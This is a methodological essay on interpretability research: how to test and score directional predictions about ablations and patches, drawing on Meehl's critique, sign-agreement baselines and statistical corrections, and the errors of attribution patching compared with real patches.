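Meehl's deeper complaint was about directional predictions themselves. He observed that theories in psychology usually predict that one group will score higher than another, but not by how much. But two groups that differ in one respect nearly always differ at least slightly in others. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken were analysing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, with 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant association in 91% of the pairs of variables.

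Suppose we pair theories at random with unrelated experiments, and count a theory as successful whenever the experimental group scores higher than the control group. If there is always some difference between the groups, and the measurements are precise enough to detect it, the theories will succeed half the time. Cruder measurements would miss some of these lucky successes, so improving the experiment makes a worthless theory more likely to pass. In physics, where theories typically predict a value, better measurements narrow the range of acceptable results and make the test harder to pass. Meehl compared success in psychology to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days of the month.

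Swoyer and Monson (1975) pointed out that this contrast is between predicting a direction and predicting a value, whichever science makes the prediction, so it also applies to interpretability. Meehl conceded that the argument was somewhat weaker for true experiments than for comparisons of existing groups, but he thought it was still strong because "everything in the brain is connected with everything else". The same is largely true of a transformer, whose components share the residual stream. The effect on a given input is also a fixed quantity, so even a tiny effect can be measured without sampling error, which puts interpretability close to the perfect precision that Meehl treated as a limit.

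Meehl also regarded one half as a lower bound on how often a worthless hypothesis predicts the correct direction. Ablations can raise that rate because many ablations damage the model in a general way. A prediction that removing a component will make the right answer less likely may come true because of that damage, whatever the component does.

All this is a severe problem if a correct direction is supposed to establish a hypothesis, but much less of one if it is only a requirement for staying in contention. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are right and 80 are worthless. The right ones pass 90% of the time, failing only because of faulty auxiliary assumptions, and the worthless ones pass half the time.

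| | Right | Worthless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted direction correct | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Predicted direction wrong | 2 | 40 | 42 |

Researchers who accepted every hypothesis that passed would be wrong in 40 of 58 cases (69%), while those who set aside every hypothesis that failed would be right in 40 of 42 (95%). Meehl noted the same asymmetry. Inferring a theory from a successful prediction is formally invalid, but a false prediction deductively refutes the theory, at least if the auxiliary assumptions hold.

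His objection still limits what the bar can achieve. In the example, the share of right hypotheses rises only from 20% to 31%. If 80% of the worthless ones pass because of general damage, the share among those that pass is 22%. Failures would still be informative, since 16 of the 18 failed hypotheses would be worthless, but few hypotheses would fail. The test is therefore most useful when general damage would not satisfy the prediction. Researchers can predict an increase where damage would cause a decrease, or opposite changes on two sets of prompts, as in the study of expert and user claims. They can also compare the effect with that of ablating randomly chosen components.

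Another defence is to stop counting tiny effects. In *Rationality in Psychological Research*, Serlin and Lapsley answered Meehl with the good-enough principle, under which researchers decide in advance how close a result must be to count as agreeing with a theory. Interpretability researchers could similarly set a minimum effect size, so that a change of 0.001 logits in the right direction would not count as support. The test would then consider size as well as direction.

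### Other minimum standards

Several criteria other than direction could serve as the first requirement. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* proposes falsifiability and reproducibility as minimal but not sufficient criteria for acting on an interpretation. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could in principle prove it wrong, and reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism in repeated runs and the finding survives small changes. The paper adds predictions about new conditions as a third standard, and concludes that none of four common families of methods, including SAEs and probes, meets all three.

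Necessity under ablation is another candidate, but its definition varies. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) counts a component as necessary if removing it reliably damages the behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of how models choose between verb forms, requires ablation to bring the model's preference for the correct form close to zero. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead requires the difference between the predicted and measured change in a logit to stay within a fixed tolerance. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge research by whether its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, though they do not expect every study to do so.

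| Standard | Can a claim meet it with the wrong direction? | Can a claim have the right direction and fail it? | Compared with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | Yes, since a refuted claim was falsifiable | No, if the prediction was complete | Weaker |
| Reproducibility | Yes, if every run moves the wrong way | Yes, if the result appears only once | Independent |
| Necessity: removal reliably does damage | No, if the claim is that the component helps | Yes, if the damage is unreliable or the component hinders | Stronger |
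| Necessity: removal abolishes the behaviour | No, if the claim is that the component helps | Yes, if removal only weakens the behaviour | Stronger still |
| Size within a tolerance | Only if the predicted change is within the tolerance | Yes | Stronger for large effects |
| Usefulness for decisions | Yes | Yes | Independent |

When effects are small, a prediction can pass a test of size and still get the direction wrong. With a tolerance of 0.5 logits, a predicted change of +0.2 counts as matching a measured change of −0.1, because they differ by only 0.3. A size test therefore guarantees the right direction only when the predicted change is larger than the tolerance. The guide that contains *The Neuroscience Lens* requires a confirmed quantitative prediction only at the highest of its five levels of evidence, described on its page *Verdict Tier 5*.

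Necessity is the most serious alternative to direction as a minimum bar, since many circuit studies already test for it, but it would exclude some correct hypotheses. A component that works against the right answer is not necessary for that answer, and removing it should make the answer more likely. A test of necessity can also miss a component whose role is shared by others. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, found in a preliminary check that ablating a single SAE latent rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, probably because other latents carried the same signal. The study therefore steered each latent in both directions, which shows what the latent promotes and suppresses even when others share its role. Such a latent would fail a test of necessity but could pass a test of direction if the researcher had chosen steering as the intervention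 beforehand.

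## Scoring predictions of direction

Researchers usually have many predictions of direction to score, such as one for every head in a circuit. The natural summary is sign agreement, the share of scored cases in which the predicted and measured directions match. The same results can give very different percentages depending on which cases count, and a percentage means little unless readers know what guessing would have scored. A researcher who chooses the cases and the guessing baseline after seeing the results can usually make the predictions look good.

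### Recording the predictions

*Natural Ungrokking* is a useful model for recording predictions. The experimenters trained small language models and tracked a grammatical rule that some of them learn and then lose: after "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". They tried to control the rule by editing the training text rather than the models' activations. They predicted that changing "she" to "he" after girls' names would destroy the rule, and that adding sentences that follow the rule would restore it in models that had lost it. They committed each prediction to version control, which keeps a dated history, before reading the relevant data, and they logged later changes as amendments.

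Their list has 42 entries on these and other questions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were unscoreable. The pass rate is 65% without the unscoreable entries and 52% with them. Many entries, including one that failed by 0.008, predicted a threshold or an ordering instead of a direction, so neither rate should be compared with the 50% expected from guessing a direction at random.

An entry was unscoreable if the measurement or the edit failed a check chosen in advance. For example, when the experimenters changed 64.5% of the relevant pronouns, two unrelated grammatical abilities also got worse in two of the three training runs. The experimenters discarded both predictions for that edit, even though the results matched them. This is some evidence that the checks were not a way to remove failed predictions.

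The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. The study made 12 predictions about the two main kinds of edit to the pronoun rule. Four could not be scored, and five of the other eight were right. The three wrong predictions were all about attempts to restore the rule. The full list splits one of the 12 into two entries, and counting those separately makes the score six out of nine.

Intermediate grades cause a similar problem. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) recorded a predicted range for the average score on each of 12 tasks before running any models. All 12 averages were above their predicted ranges. The paper grades six predictions as falsified and the other six as partially confirmed, because those averages were only slightly too high. The number of successes is therefore either six or zero, depending on whether partial confirmation counts. Predictions of direction leave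 less room for this ambiguity, but a researcher who wants an intermediate grade such as "right direction, too small" should define it beforehand.

### When the measured direction is wrong

Most predictions are about the average effect over a large population of inputs, but researchers test only a sample. If the true average is close to zero and the effects vary a lot from input to input, the sample average can easily have the wrong sign.

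Suppose an ablation's true average effect is to raise the logit difference by 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1 logit across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average (its typical sampling error) is 1/√100 = 0.1, so the true effect is only half a standard error from zero. The measured average will be negative about 31% of the time, so someone who always predicted the true direction in such cases would be scored as correct only about 69% of the time.

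One response is to count only statistically significant effects, meaning those at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, point out that even these can have the wrong sign. They define the Type S error rate as the probability that an estimate has the wrong sign, given that it is significant. If the true effect is *d* standard errors above zero and the sampling errors follow a normal distribution, this is

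Φ(−1.96 − *d*) / [Φ(−1.96 − *d*) + Φ(*d* − 1.96)],

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The numerator is the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction, and the denominator is the chance of any significant result, known as the power.

| True effect, in standard errors | Wrong sign, all estimates | Power | Wrong sign, significant estimates (Type S) |
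|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 52% | 0.007% |
| 2.8 | 0.3% | 80% | 0.0001% |

Gelman and Carlin conclude that Type S errors become a problem when power is below about 10%. Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had a daughter first 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant, with a standard error of 3.3. But known influences on the sex ratio rarely shift it by more than a point or two. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average. If the true difference were 0.1 points, the chance of the wrong sign would be 46%.

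Interpretability researchers can usually fix the problem by running more prompts. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error in the invented example falls to 0.02 and the chance of measuring the wrong direction falls to 0.6%. The risk is greater in a scan of thousands of components, most of which have tiny average effects. Some of the effects that reach significance will have been measured in the wrong direction, and a correct prediction about one of them will count as a miss.

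Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, calls Type S errors conceptually incoherent and argues that the calculation just reproduces quantities statisticians already had, such as the error rate of a one-sided test. Gelman replied that the idea helps people understand what goes wrong when researchers select results for significance, and he still recommends it for planning studies. The dispute matters little for scoring directions, which only requires knowing how often the measured sign is likely to be wrong.

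### Effects near zero and silent predictions

Some effects are so close to zero that their direction can't be trusted, however many prompts the researcher runs. Rounding in the model's arithmetic can decide the sign of a very small effect. Effects within a band around zero should therefore count as "no change", and the width of the band should be based on something other than the results being scored. One way is to make interventions of the same size in random directions and set the band wide enough to contain, say, 95% of their effects. Agarwal and colleagues similarly compare every effect with those of matched random interventions instead of with zero.

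The researcher then has to decide how to score the effects inside the band. Suppose 30 of 100 effects fall there, and the predictions match 56 of the remaining 70. Leaving out the 30 gives a sign agreement of 80%, and counting them as misses gives 56%. The first figure measures how often the hypothesis gets the direction right when the effect is outside the band. The second is more useful to someone choosing components to intervene on, because an intervention that does nothing doesn't help them. If the predictions include "no change", the 30 cases can be scored like any others.

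Scoring also requires a rule for exact ties. *Natural Ungrokking* counts them as errors. One of its later analyses tested whether activations at each layer revealed the gender of the name in the prompt. At the first stage, the prompts being compared had identical activations, so every comparison was a tie and the accuracy was 0%. These activations contained no information about gender, although a score of 0% would normally mean that they always pointed to the wrong one, and the experimenters left that stage out.

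Some components may have no predicted direction, either because a method returns exactly zero for them or because the hypothesis doesn't cover them. If 40 of 100 cases have no prediction and 45 of the other 60 are right, the sign agreement is 45/60 = 75% if the 40 are excluded and 45/100 = 45% if they count as wrong. Guessing those 40 by coin toss would get about 20 right, for a total of about 65%.

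The 45% can mislead because it looks worse than guessing, even though the method was right three times out of four when it made a prediction. Guo and colleagues use this stricter rule, which lowers the scores of the linear probes they test because those probes often predict no change. The 75% can also mislead, because a method could score well by predicting only the easiest cases. It is therefore best to report both the share of cases with a prediction, here 60%, and the agreement among those cases.

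### What guessing would score

Suppose 15 of 20 predictions are right. If each direction is equally likely and the cases are independent, the probability of getting at least 15 right by guessing is about 0.021, because 21,700 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses have 15 or more right. This is the one-sided binomial sign test, and both of its assumptions often fail in interpretability.

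The two directions are seldom equally likely, because most ablations impair the model. If 80% of the ablations in a study lower the output measure, someone who knows nothing about the components can score 80% by always predicting "lower". Meehl's lower bound of one half is therefore far too low a baseline for such a study.

The invented results below are for 200 ablations of this kind. The researcher predicted "lower" for 90% of them and was right in 155 + 15 = 170 cases, or 85%.

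| | Measure fell | Measure rose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted "lower" | 155 | 25 | 180 |
| Predicted "raise" | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If someone shuffled these predictions at random among the components, they would still agree with the measurements in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases on average. A chance-corrected score, usually Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over this figure as a share of the largest improvement possible:

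(0.85 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.42.

A score of 0 means the predictions did no better than shuffled ones, and 1 means perfect agreement. Another option is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the decreases and the increases. Here those rates are 155/160 = 97% and 15/40 = 38%, so the balanced accuracy is 67%. Always predicting "lower" would get 50%.

Another test compares the predictions directly with the rule "always lower". The two differ only in the 20 cases where the researcher predicted "raise". The researcher was right in 15 of these and the rule in five, so the probability of doing this well by luck is again 0.021 if the cases are independent. The other 180 predictions were mostly right, but they are no evidence that the researcher predicts better than the rule.

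*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tested predictions of direction on the language model Qwen3-32B. The experimenters took reasoning that the model had already written and replayed it after each of two prompts. One prompt offered an answer as a cue, and the other contained the same words but presented them as unrelated text. The experimenters then took part of the difference between the activations in the two runs. They used the slope of the output measure to predict whether adding this part to the second run would raise or lower the log-probability of the cued answer, then added it and measured the effect.

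The slope predicted the right direction for 73 of 82 questions (89%). Always predicting "lower" would have scored 67%, because the effect was negative for 55 of the questions. The slope got 25 of the 27 increases and 48 of the 55 decreases right, which gives a balanced accuracy of 90% and a chance-corrected score of 0.76. However, the study used no band around zero, so some of the directions it scored may belong to effects too small to be reliable.

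A more serious reservation is that sign accuracy was not the test the experimenters had planned. Their original criteria required adding the difference to raise the log-probability on average, but the average effect was −0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.012 to 0.010. They chose sign accuracy after seeing this failure, a switch the paper describes as "a change of inferential target". The original criteria tested whether the intervention generally promotes the cued answer, while sign accuracy tests whether the slope predicts the direction of the effect on a given question. Positive and negative effects can cancel out in an average even if each is predictable, so the second result may well be true. But it does not support the original claim, and it needs confirmation on new data, because researchers who try several measures after a failure will sometimes find one that succeeds by luck.

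The right baseline can be below 50%. For its analysis of gender in activations, *Natural Ungrokking* first classified each prompt using all the others, and the early scores were far below 50%. This method also scored below 50% on pure noise, so the paper replaced it with one that did not have this bias. Running the whole scoring procedure on random predictions is an easy way to catch such problems.

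### Cases that are not independent

Two hundred cases rarely provide as much information as 200 independent tests. Prompts may share a template, and ablated heads may belong to the same part of a circuit. If a hypothesis correctly predicts one case, it is likely to predict related cases correctly too.

For groups of equal size *m*, where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group, the effective number of independent cases is

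*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For 200 cases in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within groups, the effective number of cases is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 36. Suppose 75% of the predictions are right. Treating the cases as independent gives an approximate 95% interval of 69–81%, but with 36 effective cases the interval is 61–89%. Only the wider interval is consistent with the predictions being no better than a rule that scores 67%. Adding more cases to the same groups would not help much, because even with 1,000 cases in each group, the effective number would stay below 40.

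When the correlation is unknown, researchers usually resample whole groups. They draw groups at random with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* had 348 pieces of recorded reasoning from only 82 questions. It averaged the effects for each question before taking the sign, then resampled questions 5,000 times, which gave an interval of 82–95% for the 89% accuracy. Treating all 348 pieces as independent would have made the interval about half as wide.

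Registered predictions can be related in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues registered 29 checks for five models, and 23 passed. For each model, they ran the causal tests on the same few layers, chosen from earlier data. One poor choice of layers could therefore cause several misses, which would not be independent evidence against the method. The same applies to successes that depend on a single correct guess.

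### Looking at the results early

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that researchers chose the number of cases beforehand. But they often look at the results after, say, 100 cases and then decide whether to continue. Each look is another chance to get a good score by luck. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 19% of the time if researchers stop at the first significant result.

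Asiaee proposes confidence sequences as a solution. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each case, and the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least 95%. The researcher can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. The method requires scores between 0 and 1, so it suits sign agreement, where a match can count as 1 and a miss as 0.

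The simplest version starts from an interval for a sample size chosen in advance. With *n* independent scores between 0 and 1 and an allowed error probability δ, the true mean lies within √[ln(2/δ) / (2*n*)] of the observed mean with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow a check after every case, the method divides δ among the checks, giving the one after case *n* a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²). These shares add up to δ, so the total risk of error never exceeds δ (here 5%), however long the study runs.

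A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than a method with a fixed sample size. After 200 cases with 75% agreement, the fixed-sample interval is 65–85%, while the confidence sequence gives 56–94%. Both intervals are cautious because the formula ignores how much the scores vary.

Asiaee also describes a more efficient version based on betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the true agreement is 60%, choosing each bet before seeing the next case. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against 60%. The method runs the same game against every possible value of the agreement, and the interval consists of the values for which the gambler has not reached $20.

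The two methods can need very different numbers of prompts. On the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested whether restoring a circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 90% of the clean logit difference on average. Confirming this took 102 prompts with the betting method and 1,875 with the simpler one. In a separate experiment on an image classifier, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten cases and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 repetitions, the intervals from both methods contained the true value at least as often as the guaranteed rate.

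A researcher can compare a hypothesis with a baseline such as "always lower" by scoring both on the same cases and applying the confidence sequence to the difference in their scores, stopping when the interval excludes zero. The cases must still be independent draws. If they come in groups, the researcher can treat each group's share of correct predictions as a single observation.

A confidence sequence accounts for repeated looks at one question, but not for searching many questions for the best answer. Someone who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the most impressive one needs a further correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% error allowance equally, which leaves about 0.035% for each head. Researchers may also want to concentrate on inputs where the hypothesis seems to fail. Asiaee allows this kind of targeting for interventions, provided that the researcher chooses the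 sampling rule before seeing each new result and weights the scores to compensate. For example, if a type of intervention is sampled twice as often as originally planned, each of its scores counts half as much.

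## Gradient attribution: the local slope and the full effect

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without performing it. Each estimate is positive or negative, so it is a directional prediction, and a researcher can get one for every component of a model at once. The method assumes that the output measure changes at a constant rate from the original activation to its replacement. If the rate changes along the way, the predicted direction can be wrong.

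### When the direction flips

As before, the true effect of a patch is *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*), where the patch changes a component's activation *a* by δ and *M* is the output measure. The gradient ∇*M*(*a*) contains the slope of *M* with respect to each number in *a*. Attribution patching multiplies each slope by the corresponding entry of δ and adds up the products:

estimate = ∇*M*(*a*) · δ.

By Taylor's theorem, the error (the true effect minus the estimate) has two parts:

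error = ½ δᵀ*H*δ + remainder.

The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the slopes change with the activation. Doubling a small patch doubles the estimate but multiplies the curvature term ½ δᵀ*H*δ by four and the remainder by about eight, so the estimate is most reliable for small patches.

The estimate has the wrong direction when the error has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. If the remainder is negligible, the same condition applies to the curvature term alone. One example is *M*(*a*) = *a* − *a*², starting from *a* = 0. The slope there is 1, the second derivative is −2 everywhere, and the remainder is zero.

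| δ | Estimate | Curvature term | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | +2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | 2 |

The reliability score in the last column, from Zhang and Wang, is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate, or |δᵀ*H*δ| / (2|estimate|). When the score is below 1, the curvature term is too small to reverse the estimate's sign. A score above 1 doesn't determine the direction, because the score ignores the sign of the curvature. For example, the score is 2 for both δ = 2 and δ = −2, but the curvature reverses the estimate in the first case and reinforces it in the second. Adding the curvature term to the estimate and taking the sign of the sum is a better way to predict the direction.

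The remainder can still make the predicted direction wrong. Zhang and Wang derive a limit on it from how quickly the curvature changes along the path, but that rate has to be estimated. With estimates from three points on each path, the limit held for 82% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A low score is therefore good evidence for a direction but doesn't guarantee it.

### Saturation and cancellation

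In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the method's estimates with real patches in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, using the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But a least-squares slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation was √0.27, or about 0.52, so the estimates and measurements were almost equally spread out, and the low slope mostly reflects scatter.

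Even so, ranking connections by the size of these estimates recovered previously published circuits better, on average across three tasks, than an established search method based on real patches. Such a ranking can be useful even when many of the estimates are inaccurate. But Syed and colleagues ranked the connections by absolute value, which discards the direction of each estimated effect.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways the method can miss important components. The first is saturation. The function that produces attention weights is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1, so the slope there can miss the effect of a large change. Suppose a patch lowers an attention score from 8 to −2, which cuts the corresponding weight from 0.9997 to 0.12. The slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.003.

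Saturation alone makes the estimate too small but leaves its direction correct, because lowering the score still lowers the weight. The direction can be wrong if the component also affects the output by another route. Suppose the output measure moves one for one with that attention weight, and the patch also raises the measure by 0.1 through the other route. The true effect is then about −0.78, while the estimate is about +0.10.

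The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output measure by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of +0.1. If we overestimate the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is +0.01, and the component looks unimportant. Kramár and colleagues were concerned with missing components in this way, but overestimating the indirect effect by 20% gives a total of −0.08, which has the wrong sign.

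Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly before using slopes for the rest of the model. To prevent cancellation, it also blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The final score has no sign, so it can't serve as a directional prediction. Kramár and colleagues use it to choose components for real patches, which show the direction of the effect.

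The output measure can also make the starting point flat. Syed and colleagues point out that the KL divergence from the original output is zero before any patch and can't go lower. Its slope there is therefore zero in every direction, so attribution patching predicts that no component has any effect.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang provide the broadest comparison between attribution patching and real patches. They tested seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters. The first task was the choice between Mary and John. The second was to continue sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and the third was to complete factual statements. They measured the log-probability of the correct next token.

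The main metric, top-5 relative error, covers the five components with the largest true effects. It is the mean absolute error of those components' estimated effects, divided by the range of true effects. For attribution patching, it was between 7.4% and 68.7% across 14 combinations of model and task.

Their correction adds the curvature term to the estimate. The full Hessian would be enormous, but a second backward pass can compute *H*δ without building it. One step of this correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The table shows some of the cases.

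| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The exception was Pythia-410M on the names task, where a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches so large that the remainder outweighs the curvature term. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps and recalculating the slope and curvature before each one brought the error below its original level.

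A correction can also reverse the sign of an estimate that was right. Let *M*(*a*) = *a* − *a*² + *a*³/2, again starting from 0 with δ = 2. The true effect and the uncorrected estimate are both +2, but adding the curvature term of −4 changes the estimate to −2. For a hypothesis about a single component, carrying out the patch is safer and takes one extra run of the model.

These figures give the size of errors but not their direction. The appendices of *When Attribution Patching Lies* cover error sizes, rankings and the recovery of known circuits, but not how often the estimate has the wrong sign. That rate can't be calculated from the main metric, because an error of the same size can flip the sign of a small effect but not a large one. For example, if true effects range from −0.2 to +0.8, an error of 20% of the range is 0.2, which could turn an effect of +0.1 into an estimate of −0.1 but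 couldn't change the sign of an effect of +0.8.

Other results suggest that most directions were right for attention heads. An estimate with the wrong direction always has a relative error above 100%, and the median over all heads and prompts was only 4–7% in four of the smaller models. For the inputs to MLP neurons, the median was about 33–35% in three models. But medians give little information about the worst cases.

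The reliability score can help find those cases, though it raises many false alarms. In 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those with errors above 50%. It flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names had a high score of 1.32. Attribution patching underestimated its effect, giving 0.174 when the measured effect was 0.765. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404.

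Zhang and Wang also traced where the curvature arises. The curvature of the output measure was 2 to 66 times larger than that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond to the patch, so examining the component in isolation can't show whether an estimate has the right direction.

Attribution patching's errors on different components are often related. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched every MLP neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B. The summed errors of attribution patching were only 1.4–1.8% of the summed effects, but in roughly half of the prompt-layer combinations, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign.

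A shared error can give many small effects the wrong estimated sign at once. If the estimates for a layer are all 0.002 too low, every neuron whose true effect lies between 0 and +0.002 gets a negative estimate. These mistakes have a single cause, so they shouldn't count as independent failures in a sign test.

Zhang and colleagues use the pattern to correct the estimates. They patch 64 representative neurons in a layer, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the neurons they haven't patched. They then use another 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

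Such corrections can fail when the measured sample isn't representative. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues learned each attention head's average error from earlier prompts. On factual statements, adding this average back reduced the error of the average effects by 75–79%. On the names task in one Qwen model, the correction increased the error by 52%, probably because they had measured mainly heads with large estimates. They show that adding a correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice its size.

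### Correlations and sign rates

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports the most striking failures of attribution patching. It trained five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 parameters, to keep track of nested brackets, and used attribution patching to predict how replacing each of ten components with its average would change the loss. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were −0.218, −0.194, −0.632, +0.110 and +0.585. Across the six layers of Pythia-70m, the correlation was 0.05, and the predicted effects were 10 to 100 times too small.

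The study attributes this to slopes becoming small and noisy once training has converged. That explanation fits the bracket models, which were trained with a target of 99.99% accuracy. When a model gives the right answer nearly all the probability, the loss is close to its minimum of zero and small changes hardly affect it. The explanation is less convincing for Pythia-70m, because its predictions of ordinary text are far from certain.

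A negative correlation between predicted and measured effects doesn't mean that most predicted directions were wrong, because correlation is based on how each effect differs from the average, not on whether it is above or below zero. Suppose the predicted effects of three components are 1, 2 and 3, and the measured effects are 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is −1, but all three directions are right. If the predictions are −3, −2 and −1 and the measurements are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is +1, but all three directions are wrong.

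The samples are also small. Treating the six layers of Pythia-70m as independent gives an approximate 95% interval of −0.79 to 0.83 for the correlation, which excludes very little. The evidence that some predictions for the bracket models had the wrong direction is indirect. The predictions clustered near zero with mixed signs, while ablating heads in the first model never noticeably lowered the loss and raised it by as much as 23. These results show that attribution patching can fail badly, but they don't establish how often it gets the direction wrong.

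Correlations in other models are much higher. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects for the heads of Llama-3.1-70B and found a correlation of 0.983, but the rank correlation was only 0.60. A few large effects can dominate an ordinary correlation, so it can be high even if the estimated order or sign of many small effects is wrong.

The accuracy of attribution patching also depends on the model, so a check on one model may not apply to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) studied two models that control robots. For GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946. For π0.5, the agreement was poor, and attribution patching increasingly underestimated the effects in later layers.

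The few direct checks of sign are encouraging. The slope gave the right direction for 89% of questions in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. For ablations of single SAE latents, Guo and colleagues found that slope-based predictions had the right sign far more often than probe-based ones. Ablating one latent is usually a small change, which favours slope-based methods. In GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found correlations above 0.999 between estimated and measured effects for about 2,500 latents in each of two layers.

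A simpler kind of attribution does much worse. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, studied two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The score is a weighted sum of the final activations, so Nadaf could calculate each component's direct contribution exactly. The average rank correlations between these contributions and the effects of real patches were −0.256 and −0.027. A direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers do in response. Attribution patching includes those responses but assumes they are proportional to the change in activation.

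### Predictions that cannot fail

Integrated gradients is a method that averages the slope over the whole path from the original activation to its replacement. If only the patched component moves along that path, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

∫₀¹ ∇*M*(*a* + *t*δ) · δ d*t* = *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*).

The left side is the integrated-gradients estimate and the right side is the true effect. In the first example, the slope of *a* − *a*² falls steadily from 1 at *a* = 0 to −3 at *a* = 2. Its average is −1, so the estimate is −1 × 2 = −2, which equals the true effect. The slope at the midpoint gives the same estimate. *Whose Effect Is It?* also found that midpoint slopes gave estimates close to the true effect in language models.

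*Polymorphism Is Rotation* replaced attribution patching with integrated gradients, averaging the slope over 32 points. The correlation with measured effects rose above 0.9995 for every bracket model and to 0.98 for Pythia-70m. This agreement confirms that the calculation works, but it isn't evidence for any hypothesis about what the components do.

This is because the calculation never uses the hypothesis. Suppose one researcher believes that a head counts how deeply brackets are nested, and another believes that it checks whether they match. Integrated gradients gives both the same prediction, which comes true because it is another way of calculating the measured effect. Attribution patching doesn't use the hypothesis either, so its agreement with a real patch tests only how accurate the approximation is.

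A strict pass mark can't fix such a test. The study set four numerical thresholds before the analysis, but it built its description of the first bracket model from that model's own weights and then applied the thresholds to the same model.

| What has to match | Pass mark | Result on the same model | Could a wrong hypothesis fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the model and the intended algorithm | KL divergence below 0.0001 | 1.74 times the limit | Yes |
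| Weights of the model and the description | Mean squared error below 0.001 | 0 | No, because the weights are copied |
| Predicted and measured patch effects | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed | No, apart from numerical error |
| Predicted and measured ablation effects | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed | No, apart from numerical error |

The study acknowledges that the last three passes are automatic. Its more meaningful test used the first model to predict the effects of components in models trained from other random starting points. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well short of 0.99. This counts against the claim that the same description applies, component by component, to every model. The predicted directions could still all have been right, since a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with perfect sign agreement.

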